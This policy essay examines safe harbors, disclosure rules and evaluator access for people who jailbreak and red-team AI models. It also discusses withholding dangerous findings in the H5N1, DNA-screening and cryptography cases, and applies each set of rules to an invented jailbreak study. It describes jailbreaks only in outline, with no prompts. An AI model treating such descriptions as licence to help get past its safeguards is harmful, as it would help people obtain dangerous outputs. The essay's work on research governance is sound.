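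The technical safe harbor deals with account bans. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith, let anyone it suspended appeal, and reinstate anyone suspended wrongly. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Most testers are unlikely to be sued over a jailbreak, but a moderation system can close their accounts on the first day. The Copyright Office later used the paper's point that legal protection doesn't stop suspensions as a reason to refuse the AI exemption.

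The paper also reports that the authors and their colleagues had noticed some researchers choosing milder attacks over dangerous ones, or testing text instead of more shocking images, because they didn't know how companies would react. If that is common, fear of a ban keeps people from testing for the flaws that matter most. The evidence is informal, and the authors warn that it leaves out everyone who gave up before starting. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that less well-connected researchers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they criticize.

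### The survey of company policies

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reason for a block | Offers an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
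| Meta | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but its usage policy allows adversarial testing | No | No | No |

A formal appeals process may do little to protect researchers. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that Midjourney had one but suspended researchers more often than any other company its authors knew of. OpenAI had no protection for safety research until it read an early draft of the paper and added "academic model safety research" to its policy. The authors still found the scope unclear, and they got no reply when they wrote to OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treated research.

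Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its models, but users had to immediately report any output that broke its policy and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. A tester who obtained a poison recipe could therefore describe the failure in a paper but couldn't try the recipe or share it. The rule didn't cover storage, but unlike the proposed safe harbor, it dealt directly with the output.

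In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to the US government for a safe harbor in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI told policymakers that a safe harbor should be a top priority.

### Flaw reports and rules of engagement

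Longpre and a larger group of researchers followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed rules of engagement for people who report flaws in AI systems and a standard form that would make their reports easier for companies to reproduce and sort. A company that receives a vague complaint about a chatbot may not be able to tell whether the tester found a new weakness or a single odd answer.

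The 2024 paper had already listed some rules of engagement borrowed from security research. One requires testers to keep details confidential for an agreed period, or for as long as publishing them would be illegal.

Like other disclosure deadlines, that rule is weak when a jailbreak still works at the end of the period. Longpre and colleagues observe that disclosure policies typically have further criteria "for the most dangerous exploits," but their own list includes none.

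### HackerOne's safe harbor

HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026, after the Justice Department had left its charging policy unchanged. Companies with programs on HackerOne's platform can adopt this standard text. HackerOne presented it as a companion to the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, its 2022 text for ordinary security research (HackerOne, 2026). The Gold Standard's definition of good faith closely follows the Justice Department's.

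| Part of the definition | Gold Standard | AI safe harbor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | "Solely" good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction |
| What the tester looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| Conduct | Designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public | Same |
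| Use of the findings | Primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices, machines or online services, or their users | Primarily to promote the security or safety of the AI system or its users |

The changes mostly help jailbreak testers. Dropping "solely" removes the doubt about mixed motives, and "unintended outcome" covers dangerous answers that may not count as security flaws. Because the flaw only has to be "potential," an attack that fails can still count as research.

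However, the clause on using the findings became narrower. The Gold Standard lets a researcher use them to promote the safety of a whole class of online services. The AI version mentions only "the AI system" and its users, so it may not fully cover a tester who warns several developers about the same prompt. The copyright exemption proposed in 2024 may have the same gap.

#### The three promises

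A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises about good-faith research on its own AI systems. It exempts the research, "on a limited basis," from terms of service that would interfere with it. It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technological measures. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will make known that the research was in good faith, provided that the researcher asks and the company has the information.

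The promise not to report goes further than the 2024 draft, which covered only legal action by the company itself. A tester who submits a dangerous output might reasonably fear that the company will forward it to the police. But no company can promise to ignore a legal duty to report a crime, so the promise would be least reliable for illegal images.

The promise about third parties only requires the company to confirm what happened, although HackerOne's announcement describes it as supporting researchers. The company doesn't have to pay for a researcher's lawyer, and its confirmation won't bind a court.

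The statement also omits most of the technical safe harbor. An exemption from the terms of service should prevent a company from citing those terms to justify a ban. But the statement doesn't offer an appeal or promise to restore an account that an automated system has closed, so an authorized researcher could still be unable to log in.

Protection also depends on reporting the research to the company "while this program is active." Someone who finds a jailbreak and publishes it without telling the company isn't covered. A program that has stopped taking reports might not count as active. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a count by the maker of a security tool, found that 135 of the 590 programs visible to its account had paused submissions.

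#### Exclusions and harmful outputs

The statement gives examples of conduct that may be inconsistent with good faith: withholding findings until the company pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and copying an AI system to build a competing product. The last example settles the question Morgan Reed raised at the Copyright Office's hearing.

No clause covers keeping or publishing harmful outputs, so testers have to infer the limits from the general wording on harm and safety, as they do under the Justice Department's definition. The examples of bad faith don't clarify those limits, because a recipe that a model wrote on request isn't obviously "sensitive data" taken from the company.

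HackerOne could fix much of this by adding one sentence to the statement, such as a requirement that testers collect no more of a dangerous answer than they need to prove the flaw. For now, it advises testers to ask the company before doing anything the statement doesn't clearly cover, which is sensible but only helps if the company replies.

#### Who decides, and who has adopted it

HackerOne's guidance tells companies not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. A company also may not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement. These rules are a clear improvement on the "sole discretion" clauses of 2024, although they appear in the guidance and not in the statement that companies adopt.

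Best practices are also little help in settling disputes about jailbreaks. Security researchers have decades of shared habits, but Longpre and colleagues found that people who test AI disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release prompts at all. Two experts could therefore honestly disagree about whether a published jailbreak followed good practice.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne's launch announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any company that has adopted the new text. The Gold Standard is the default for new programs, while companies have to opt in to the AI version. Pwnkit found even the Gold Standard in only 171 of the 590 programs, or 29%, more than three years after its launch.

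An adopter gets a badge on its program page, so testers can look for it before starting. But adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers. A bank could display the badge and protect people who test its customer service bot, while the developer of the model behind the bot promises them nothing. The statement expressly doesn't bind third parties, which is a serious limit because so many products run on someone else's model.

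### The EU code's promise to evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would concern about 5 to 15 companies. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

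The protection for testers is in Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released model, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip all this if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full risk assessment.

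An evaluator testing a model version with few safeguards may be able to get information about pathogens by asking directly, without a jailbreak. This makes the test quicker and the stored results more dangerous. The code lets companies set different security measures for this version, but Measure 3.5 itself has no rule for storing dangerous answers.

Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. "Technical" presumably includes account bans, so this covers both halves of the 2024 proposal. An evaluator keeps the protection by meeting five conditions:

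- not intentionally making the model unavailable to others, unless the company has expressly allowed it
- not intentionally accessing or using sensitive user data illegally and, if they come across such data, collecting only what is necessary, sharing none of it and deleting it as soon as the law allows
- not intentionally using their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security
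- not using findings to threaten anyone, though disclosure on a timetable agreed beforehand doesn't count as a threat
- following the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

The condition about significant risk to public safety plausibly covers someone who uses their access to plan an attack, or perhaps someone who knowingly spreads what they got. A hostile company could say it also covers asking a model for a weapon recipe, but that reading would make little sense, because the same chapter requires companies to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The condition is still the nearest thing in the code to a rule on handling dangerous outputs, and an evaluator would want the company to confirm in writing what it covers.

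#### The limit on delaying publication

Under the last condition, a company's disclosure procedure must bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90 days. The company can take longer only if this is "exceptionally necessary," for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

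A universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons would be an obvious case for the exception if it still worked after six weeks. Unlike the American definitions and HackerOne's text, the EU code accounts for findings that are too dangerous to publish on the normal schedule even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

The exception has no end date, though, and the measure doesn't name anyone to decide whether the exception applies. In practice the company will decide first, since it runs the procedure. A dangerous finding can also be embarrassing, so the company will have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Belgium's rules have a similar problem with long refusals, but a public agency makes the decision there. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the code, would be a natural choice to settle these disputes.

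The promise also probably covers only evaluators the company has accepted, since that is the most natural reading of "the independent external evaluators" in the ban on retaliation. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, which is more open than inviting them privately, but people still have to apply. A student who jailbreaks the public version without applying probably isn't protected.

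If a company bans an evaluator anyway, the evaluator could complain to the AI Office, but Measure 3.5 doesn't provide an appeal. The Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Developers' own policies

Leading developers have mostly kept control over who tests their models. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, accepted security research whose sole purpose was to find a reportable vulnerability. Researchers could do only what was "minimally required" to prove the flaw existed, a limit similar to Belgium's proportionality rule.

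The policy also asked researchers not to reveal a vulnerability's existence to the public or any third party without notice from Anthropic. The company said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing. The terms that CyberScoop quoted set no maximum delay, but the EU code, which Anthropic has signed, requires one. Like OpenAI's NDA, the restriction on telling third parties could stop a tester from warning other developers.

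The policy covered flaws in information systems, so a tester who got Claude to give dangerous advice couldn't assume it applied. Anyone can use Anthropic's newer reporting channel for Fable 5, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

OpenAI ran a network of outside red-teamers selected through applications. It commissioned the work and could choose who did each project, and some members took part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. These programs are useful to OpenAI, but a tester with an idea can't count on OpenAI to commission it.

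Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs, even though Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. These positions are compatible if the code protects only accepted evaluators. In that case, two people could send the same jailbreak to the same company, and only the accepted evaluator could rely on the company's promise not to retaliate.

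### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, developers began giving a few evaluators far more access than other outsiders have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have workspace at the company, use its equipment and have access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

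METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. For hazardous findings, this is a better compromise than an NDA that covers everything, because the public can learn that a safeguard failed without learning how. METR's staff also work on company equipment, so dangerous outputs can stay on machines that Anthropic already secures, whereas an independent researcher has to improvise that security.

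Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially valuable. Outside experts can examine the unpublished information and report their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially.

OpenAI had arranged outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these tests covered areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors, including METR. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

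Embedded evaluators can examine things that no outsider could, such as a model that the company hasn't released. But they need the company's permission, which it may not renew, and a team of six can't try everything that thousands of users might. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Independent researchers can help with repeatability. If METR reports that a safeguard is strong, a university lab with an ordinary account can try to break the released version, as long as the company doesn't ban the lab for trying.

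### Malicious users who claim to be researchers

The main objection to any safe harbor is that attackers would use it too. Someone who wants to make a poison could jailbreak a chatbot, claim to be doing research when the company notices, and demand to keep the account. Posing convincingly as a researcher isn't hard, and a chatbot can make it easier.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor protects anyone whose conduct follows its rules, and that this conduct can be checked afterward. Researchers can show that they reported the flaw and followed the disclosure rules. An attacker who collected recipes and told nobody has no such evidence, so is as exposed to a lawsuit as before. They take this argument from an earlier proposal to protect people who study social media.

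A safe harbor's legal promise gives an attacker almost nothing. It doesn't unlock any part of the model, and someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to worry mainly about breach of contract. An attacker could report one old jailbreak to look respectable, but a company that found evidence of a plot could still argue that the research was never in good faith.

Judging conduct afterward works much less well for account bans, because the model may answer another fifty questions before a reviewer decides that a user was lying. A developer therefore has good reason to act on the first alarming conversation, before it knows who is asking. This is why the 2024 paper adds registration and independent review to the technical safe harbor.

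Under its sketch, researchers register before they start. They give their names, affiliations and account keys, and describe their topic, their timetable and the forbidden subjects they plan to raise. When the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a matching registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, they check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the flagged conversations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing without warning.

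Suppose a company flags three people for asking the same questions about a toxin. One is a doctoral student who registered a study of chemical safeguards, another is a hobbyist who registered nothing, and the third wants to hurt someone. The student has a good chance of keeping their account. The company can't tell the hobbyist from the attacker, so both lose theirs. Registration answers the objection largely by excluding people without an institution, some of whom a safe harbor is supposed to help. The artist who documented Midjourney's copying, for example, might not have qualified.

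The company can suspend even the student's account if it still has concerns. It would then contact the student's supervisor or institution, and the student could appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer who applies published criteria and decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days. A month is a long interruption for someone testing a model that the company may soon replace, but it's reasonable when the questions concern weapons. For questions about bias or copyright, where a few more answers would do little damage, the company could leave the account open during the review.

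Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. They cite the University of Michigan, which was an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. They want the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing resources with researchers, to help select these organizations so that developers don't choose only friendly ones.

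This would take the decision away from the company whose product is being tested, but it could also make the reviewers too cautious. A university that answers for misuse gains little from approving a study of biological weapons and could be blamed if a student leaks the results. A nonprofit with its own biologists might judge such a study better, and could approve hobbyists who have shown their skill on harmless topics.

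The paper concedes that it does not fully address the counterarguments and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. Developers hold much of the evidence and could publish how many suspended users appeal as researchers, how many of those appeals succeed, and how often reinstated users turned out to be lying.

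## Publishing a result while withholding the method

Testers who are free to publish can release everything, restrict the dangerous parts to approved readers, or announce only that a weakness exists. Biologists were debating these options years before the first chatbot jailbreaks.

### The dispute over H5N1 flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

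In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously to recommend publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers explained the risks more clearly, including that ferrets hadn't died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Board members also heard that the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous mutations in wild birds. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

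The reversal also had a practical reason. The board's first plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, and officials hadn't found a workable way to do that. Export controls and freedom-of-information law were both obstacles, so in effect the journals could give the details to everyone or to no one.

### The DNA-screening study

Companies that make DNA to order can stop a dangerous design before it becomes a physical substance by using software to check each order against known toxins and pathogens. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this software would also recognize toxins that an AI tool had redesigned.

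The work began as preparation for a workshop in October 2023. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues sent redesigned sequences for the toxin ricin to four DNA companies, and nearly all of the potentially harmful ones passed screening. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told the team they probably didn't want to distribute it.

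The researchers kept their finding confidential while they looked for a fix. The project's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates the first technical report to October 27, 2023. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint describing the fix, came out at least 13 months later, in December 2024. The final paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

For the full study, the researchers used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to Heise's *Study*. The systems' results differed widely, and thousands of variants got through. After the repair, the software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to still work as toxins. Those variants matter most because redesigning a protein often stops it from working, and missing a harmless sequence endangers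 nobody. But the researchers relied on computer predictions of which variants would work and didn't make any of them, so the true detection rate for working toxins could be higher or lower.

About 3% of the most worrying variants still got through, so publishing every sequence would have given attackers a list of candidates. Withholding everything would have kept other scientists from checking the result or improving the software. *Science* accepted a compromise in which the paper reports the findings and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls the sensitive data and code.

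IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, from low-risk summaries up to the software the team used. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement also covers releasing material once it is no longer dangerous and having another organization take over if IBBIS can't continue.

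The H5N1 board lacked this kind of system. But a committee can turn away a capable researcher who has no affiliation, and approved readers can't freely discuss what they find. The system also can't prevent someone from repeating the study with the same open-source tools. Still, a company that writes screening software can get the data it needs without anyone posting it online.

Others want to apply the same idea earlier, to the tools themselves. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiers of access in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

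### Anthropic's lattice papers

In late 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of cryptography findings within a week, one in full and the other with almost no detail.

The first concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, which sets US cryptography standards, has based several new standards on hard lattice problems. They include ML-KEM, for setting up secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. These "post-quantum" standards should survive attacks by future quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use.

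On November 30 Anthropic published papers describing a quantum algorithm for attacking some of these lattice problems. Two weeks earlier, it had given the papers to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers, so anyone alarmed by the news could immediately read an independent opinion.

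The panel concluded that the attack doesn't come close to breaking the standards. Its running time is n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each structured piece of the lattice and the number of pieces stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than an exponential function such as 2^n, so the new attack is faster than the older ones when n is large enough. But the exponent includes an unspecified constant, so the formula alone doesn't give the number of steps for the standards, where n is 256. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were in base 2, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps, which large conventional computers can already perform. CIRG estimated that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also reach higher security levels by adding pieces while keeping n at 256, whereas the attack benefits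 most from a larger n.

Readers could judge the threat only because Anthropic had published the method. If it had announced a surprisingly fast attack on the replacements for today's encryption and withheld the details, many people would reasonably have feared that those replacements were unsafe. A day after publication, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, could reassure clients and readers of the security firm Trail of Bits by comparing the papers with the sizes the standards use. He advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake while hurriedly changing keys was a greater risk than the attack. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

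Full publication carries some risk here, since CIRG expects others to improve the attack. But it gives defenders time to see whether the improvements matter, and a practical version would still need a large quantum computer. The panel welcomed the papers and asked AI companies to go further by reporting what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. An attacker could learn from such a list which systems to skip, but it would give everyone else a reason to trust the systems that resisted. OpenAI's bounty agreements, by contrast, keep even failed attempts secret.

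### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

The other findings affect encryption that people use now. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about some current systems. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

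OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027.

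Outsiders could verify almost none of this. The best independent support came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. It's unclear whether British experts had repeated the work or only reviewed what the Americans gave them. NIST's statement of confidence doesn't settle the matter either, because it seems to refer to the published lattice papers, as security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He adds that the experts who know more have, as he understands it, promised to keep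 quiet, and that they risk losing access to further information if they talk.

#### What the warning gave away

The secrecy was incomplete from the start. Network operators had to know which encryption methods to remove, so the NSA published guidance with its warning. Within hours, Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, had compared the wording with the agency's usual advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that someone had probably broken or greatly weakened 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. He thought that RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap.

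Other clues didn't quite agree. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected reactions, including a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince had received a briefing but couldn't share the details, and he told people to assume that the problem affected RSA as well as elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one common elliptic curve was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. A website owner reading these statements couldn't tell whether replacing RSA was urgent.

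Withholding the method may have helped attackers less than full publication would have, but it also left defenders unsure which algorithms were affected. A skilled attacker now knows that there is something to find, as Bostrom warned, and roughly where to look. Soghoian worries that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades and knock important systems offline. A clearer warning could have named the affected algorithms without explaining the attack. Given how much Valsorda had inferred on the first day, naming them would probably have revealed little more.

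The case for withholding the attack is strong. Encryption is built into browsers, bank systems and devices that nobody has updated for years. Two rich companies that knew about the problem before almost anyone else don't expect to finish switching their own systems until 2027. If they had published a working method in December, attackers could have started using it long before most of the internet had switched.

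#### The NSA's proposed controls

The government may want to control the research as well as its publication. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a "first look" at significant findings. The sources also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already paused such research at the agency's request, and that Anthropic's pause began in October. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

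Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. According to the sources, some non-American cryptographers could also lose the right to read their own work if it is classified.

An agency that sees a finding before the public does can help plan the repair, but it also breaks codes and might prefer to keep some weaknesses for its own use. A pause stops the companies from finding the next weakness at all. In their joint statement, the companies defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

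One source noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the two companies had found the weaknesses by October, as Anthropic's pause suggests, a rival that far behind might find them in January 2027, possibly before either company has finished its own migration. This calculation is crude because a general lag in ability doesn't predict when someone will make a particular discovery. But the public warning also gives the rival an advantage.

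### Choosing between full, tiered and withheld publication

| Finding | Was there a fix? | Who could check the claim? | Would others soon find it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transmissible H5N1 | No | Suitably equipped laboratories, once the papers were out | Probably, since two laboratories already had |
| Gaps in DNA screening | Yes, though some variants still got through | Any reader in part, approved applicants in more detail | Probably, since the AI tools were open-source |
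| Lattice attack | The standards didn't yet need one | Any cryptographer | Anthropic published it |
| Withheld cryptographic weaknesses | Yes, but many systems hadn't switched | People whom governments or the companies had briefed | Probably, since two companies already had |

None of the three dangerous findings was likely to stay secret for long, so withholding the method mostly just delays its spread. How useful the delay is depends on what people do with the time. The DNA researchers used it to repair the screening software. With H5N1 there was nothing comparable to repair, and a long delay would also have kept the details from people monitoring the virus in the wild.

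How long a repair takes matters as much as whether one exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else discovers a withheld method. The method then has about a 48% chance of staying secret for seven months (0.9^7), but only a 23% chance for fourteen (0.9^14). The 10% is invented, but any steady risk compounds in the same way. It's reasonable to say nothing until a short repair is done, but if the repair will take long, the people at risk should get an early warning, even if the method stays secret, because someone else may well find it before everyone is safe.

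The number of people who have to act also matters. A handful of DNA screening companies could update their software in confidence. Replacing the internet's encryption requires millions of organizations to act, and nobody can tell all of them privately. A jailbreak of a single company's chatbot is closer to the DNA case, because the developer can change its filters without involving users. If the jailbreak also works on downloaded models, which developers can't patch, a delay only gives companies time to protect the products they still control.

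Outsiders can sometimes check a claim without seeing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a July post about some of the company's earlier work, explains that a full attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. In principle, the finder could withhold the code. An outsider could generate a key pair, share only the public key, and see whether the finder recovers the secret key. A small theoretical speedup is harder to demonstrate. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what everyone thinks it does.

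Since OpenAI and Anthropic said there was no immediate threat, they may not have had an attack they could demonstrate like this. They could still have let a panel such as CIRG examine the work in confidence and publish a verdict. The panel reached an initial view of the lattice papers in two weeks. The NSA and the companies would have had to trust a few more people, but the public would have had an opinion from experts who didn't make the discovery and don't break codes for a government. Without such a check, a company can exaggerate a finding to advertise its model or play one down to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which.

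Tiered access works best when the dangerous part of a finding can be separated from the rest. Wittmann and colleagues could report that screening had failed, and by how much, without printing the sequences. A jailbreak study can often be divided too, so that everyone sees the success rates, developers also get the prompts, and only the few experts who have to grade the dangerous answers see them. A mathematical weakness is harder to divide, because a good description of the idea may give a capable reader most of the attack.

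Whoever withholds a method should also set a date for reconsidering. The IBBIS arrangement allows later release, and Belgium's cybersecurity center treats a publication request as approved if it goes unanswered for 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date for publishing their methods. The end of their own migration, in the first half of 2027, would be a natural time to review the decision, though many slower organizations would still be exposed.

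## One jailbreak study judged under each set of rules

This case and its numbers are invented. A university team wants to measure how often a public chatbot answers questions it should refuse. The team buys an ordinary subscription and, without asking the developer, spends two weeks sending 200 forbidden requests about subjects such as poisons and explosives. The chatbot answers 30 of them (15%). Four answers, or 2% of the requests, contain enough correct detail to help someone do harm. The other 26 are vague, wrong or easy to find in a library. The team keeps the full logs on a laptop and starts writing a paper. It has told nobody outside the university.

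The table assumes that each set of rules applies to the team and to the chatbot's servers, and that Belgian and Portuguese courts would accept a jailbreak as a vulnerability. Britain's testing scheme has no row because it doesn't cover weapons instructions.

| Rules | Intent | Permission | Harm limits | Handling of outputs | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US copyright exemption for security research | Unclear, since a poison recipe may not be a security flaw | Probably fails, since the terms forbid jailbreaking | Probably passes | Passes, since the only limit concerns copyright infringement | No duty to report, but publishing the prompts may not "promote security" |
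| US Justice Department charging policy | Unclear for the same reason | Not required | Probably passes | No explicit rule | Same as the copyright exemption |
| Belgium | Passes | Not required | Doubtful, since 200 requests may be more than necessary | Fails if the team keeps the logs indefinitely | Fails, since the 24-hour deadline has passed |
| Portugal | Passes | Not required | Probably passes | Passes if the logs stay secret, with deletion due 10 days after a fix | Probably fails, since the team must report quickly |
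| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI judges the application | Fails, since the team never applied | Fails, since the team wrote its own questions | No public rule on storage | The paper would need OpenAI's consent |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | Passes | Passes if the developer has adopted the text | Probably passes | No explicit rule | Fails until the team reports to the developer |
| EU code of practice | Passes | Fails, since the developer hasn't accepted the team | Probably passes | No rule for dangerous answers | The developer can delay the paper by 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases |

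The team comes closest to passing under the Justice Department's policy, which has no explicit rule about what to do with the four dangerous answers.

### Where the rules disagree

Belgium and Portugal don't require permission because their laws exist to protect uninvited testers. The bounty and the EU code protect only people whom a developer has accepted, so this team would fail both however securely it stored its findings. The copyright exemption also requires authorization, but the team probably doesn't need it, since the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that jailbreak prompts don't in themselves violate Section 1201. The developer can still close the team's account or sue over the terms of service. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) reports that Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, took the Office's conclusion to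 mean that good-faith researchers could use such techniques without fear, which is too optimistic for this team.

The disagreement over harm limits depends on what the team is trying to prove. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium tells researchers to stop once they can demonstrate a flaw on a small scale. If the flaw is that the safeguard can fail, one answer proves it. At a 15% success rate, the team would need about seven requests on average to get that answer (1/0.15), and there would be a 13% chance that it was dangerous (4/30). If the flaw is that the safeguard fails 15% of the time, the team needs a large sample, but by sending 200 requests it accepted a 98% chance of at least one dangerous answer (1 − 0.98^200). A Belgian court could reasonably accept either description of the flaw.

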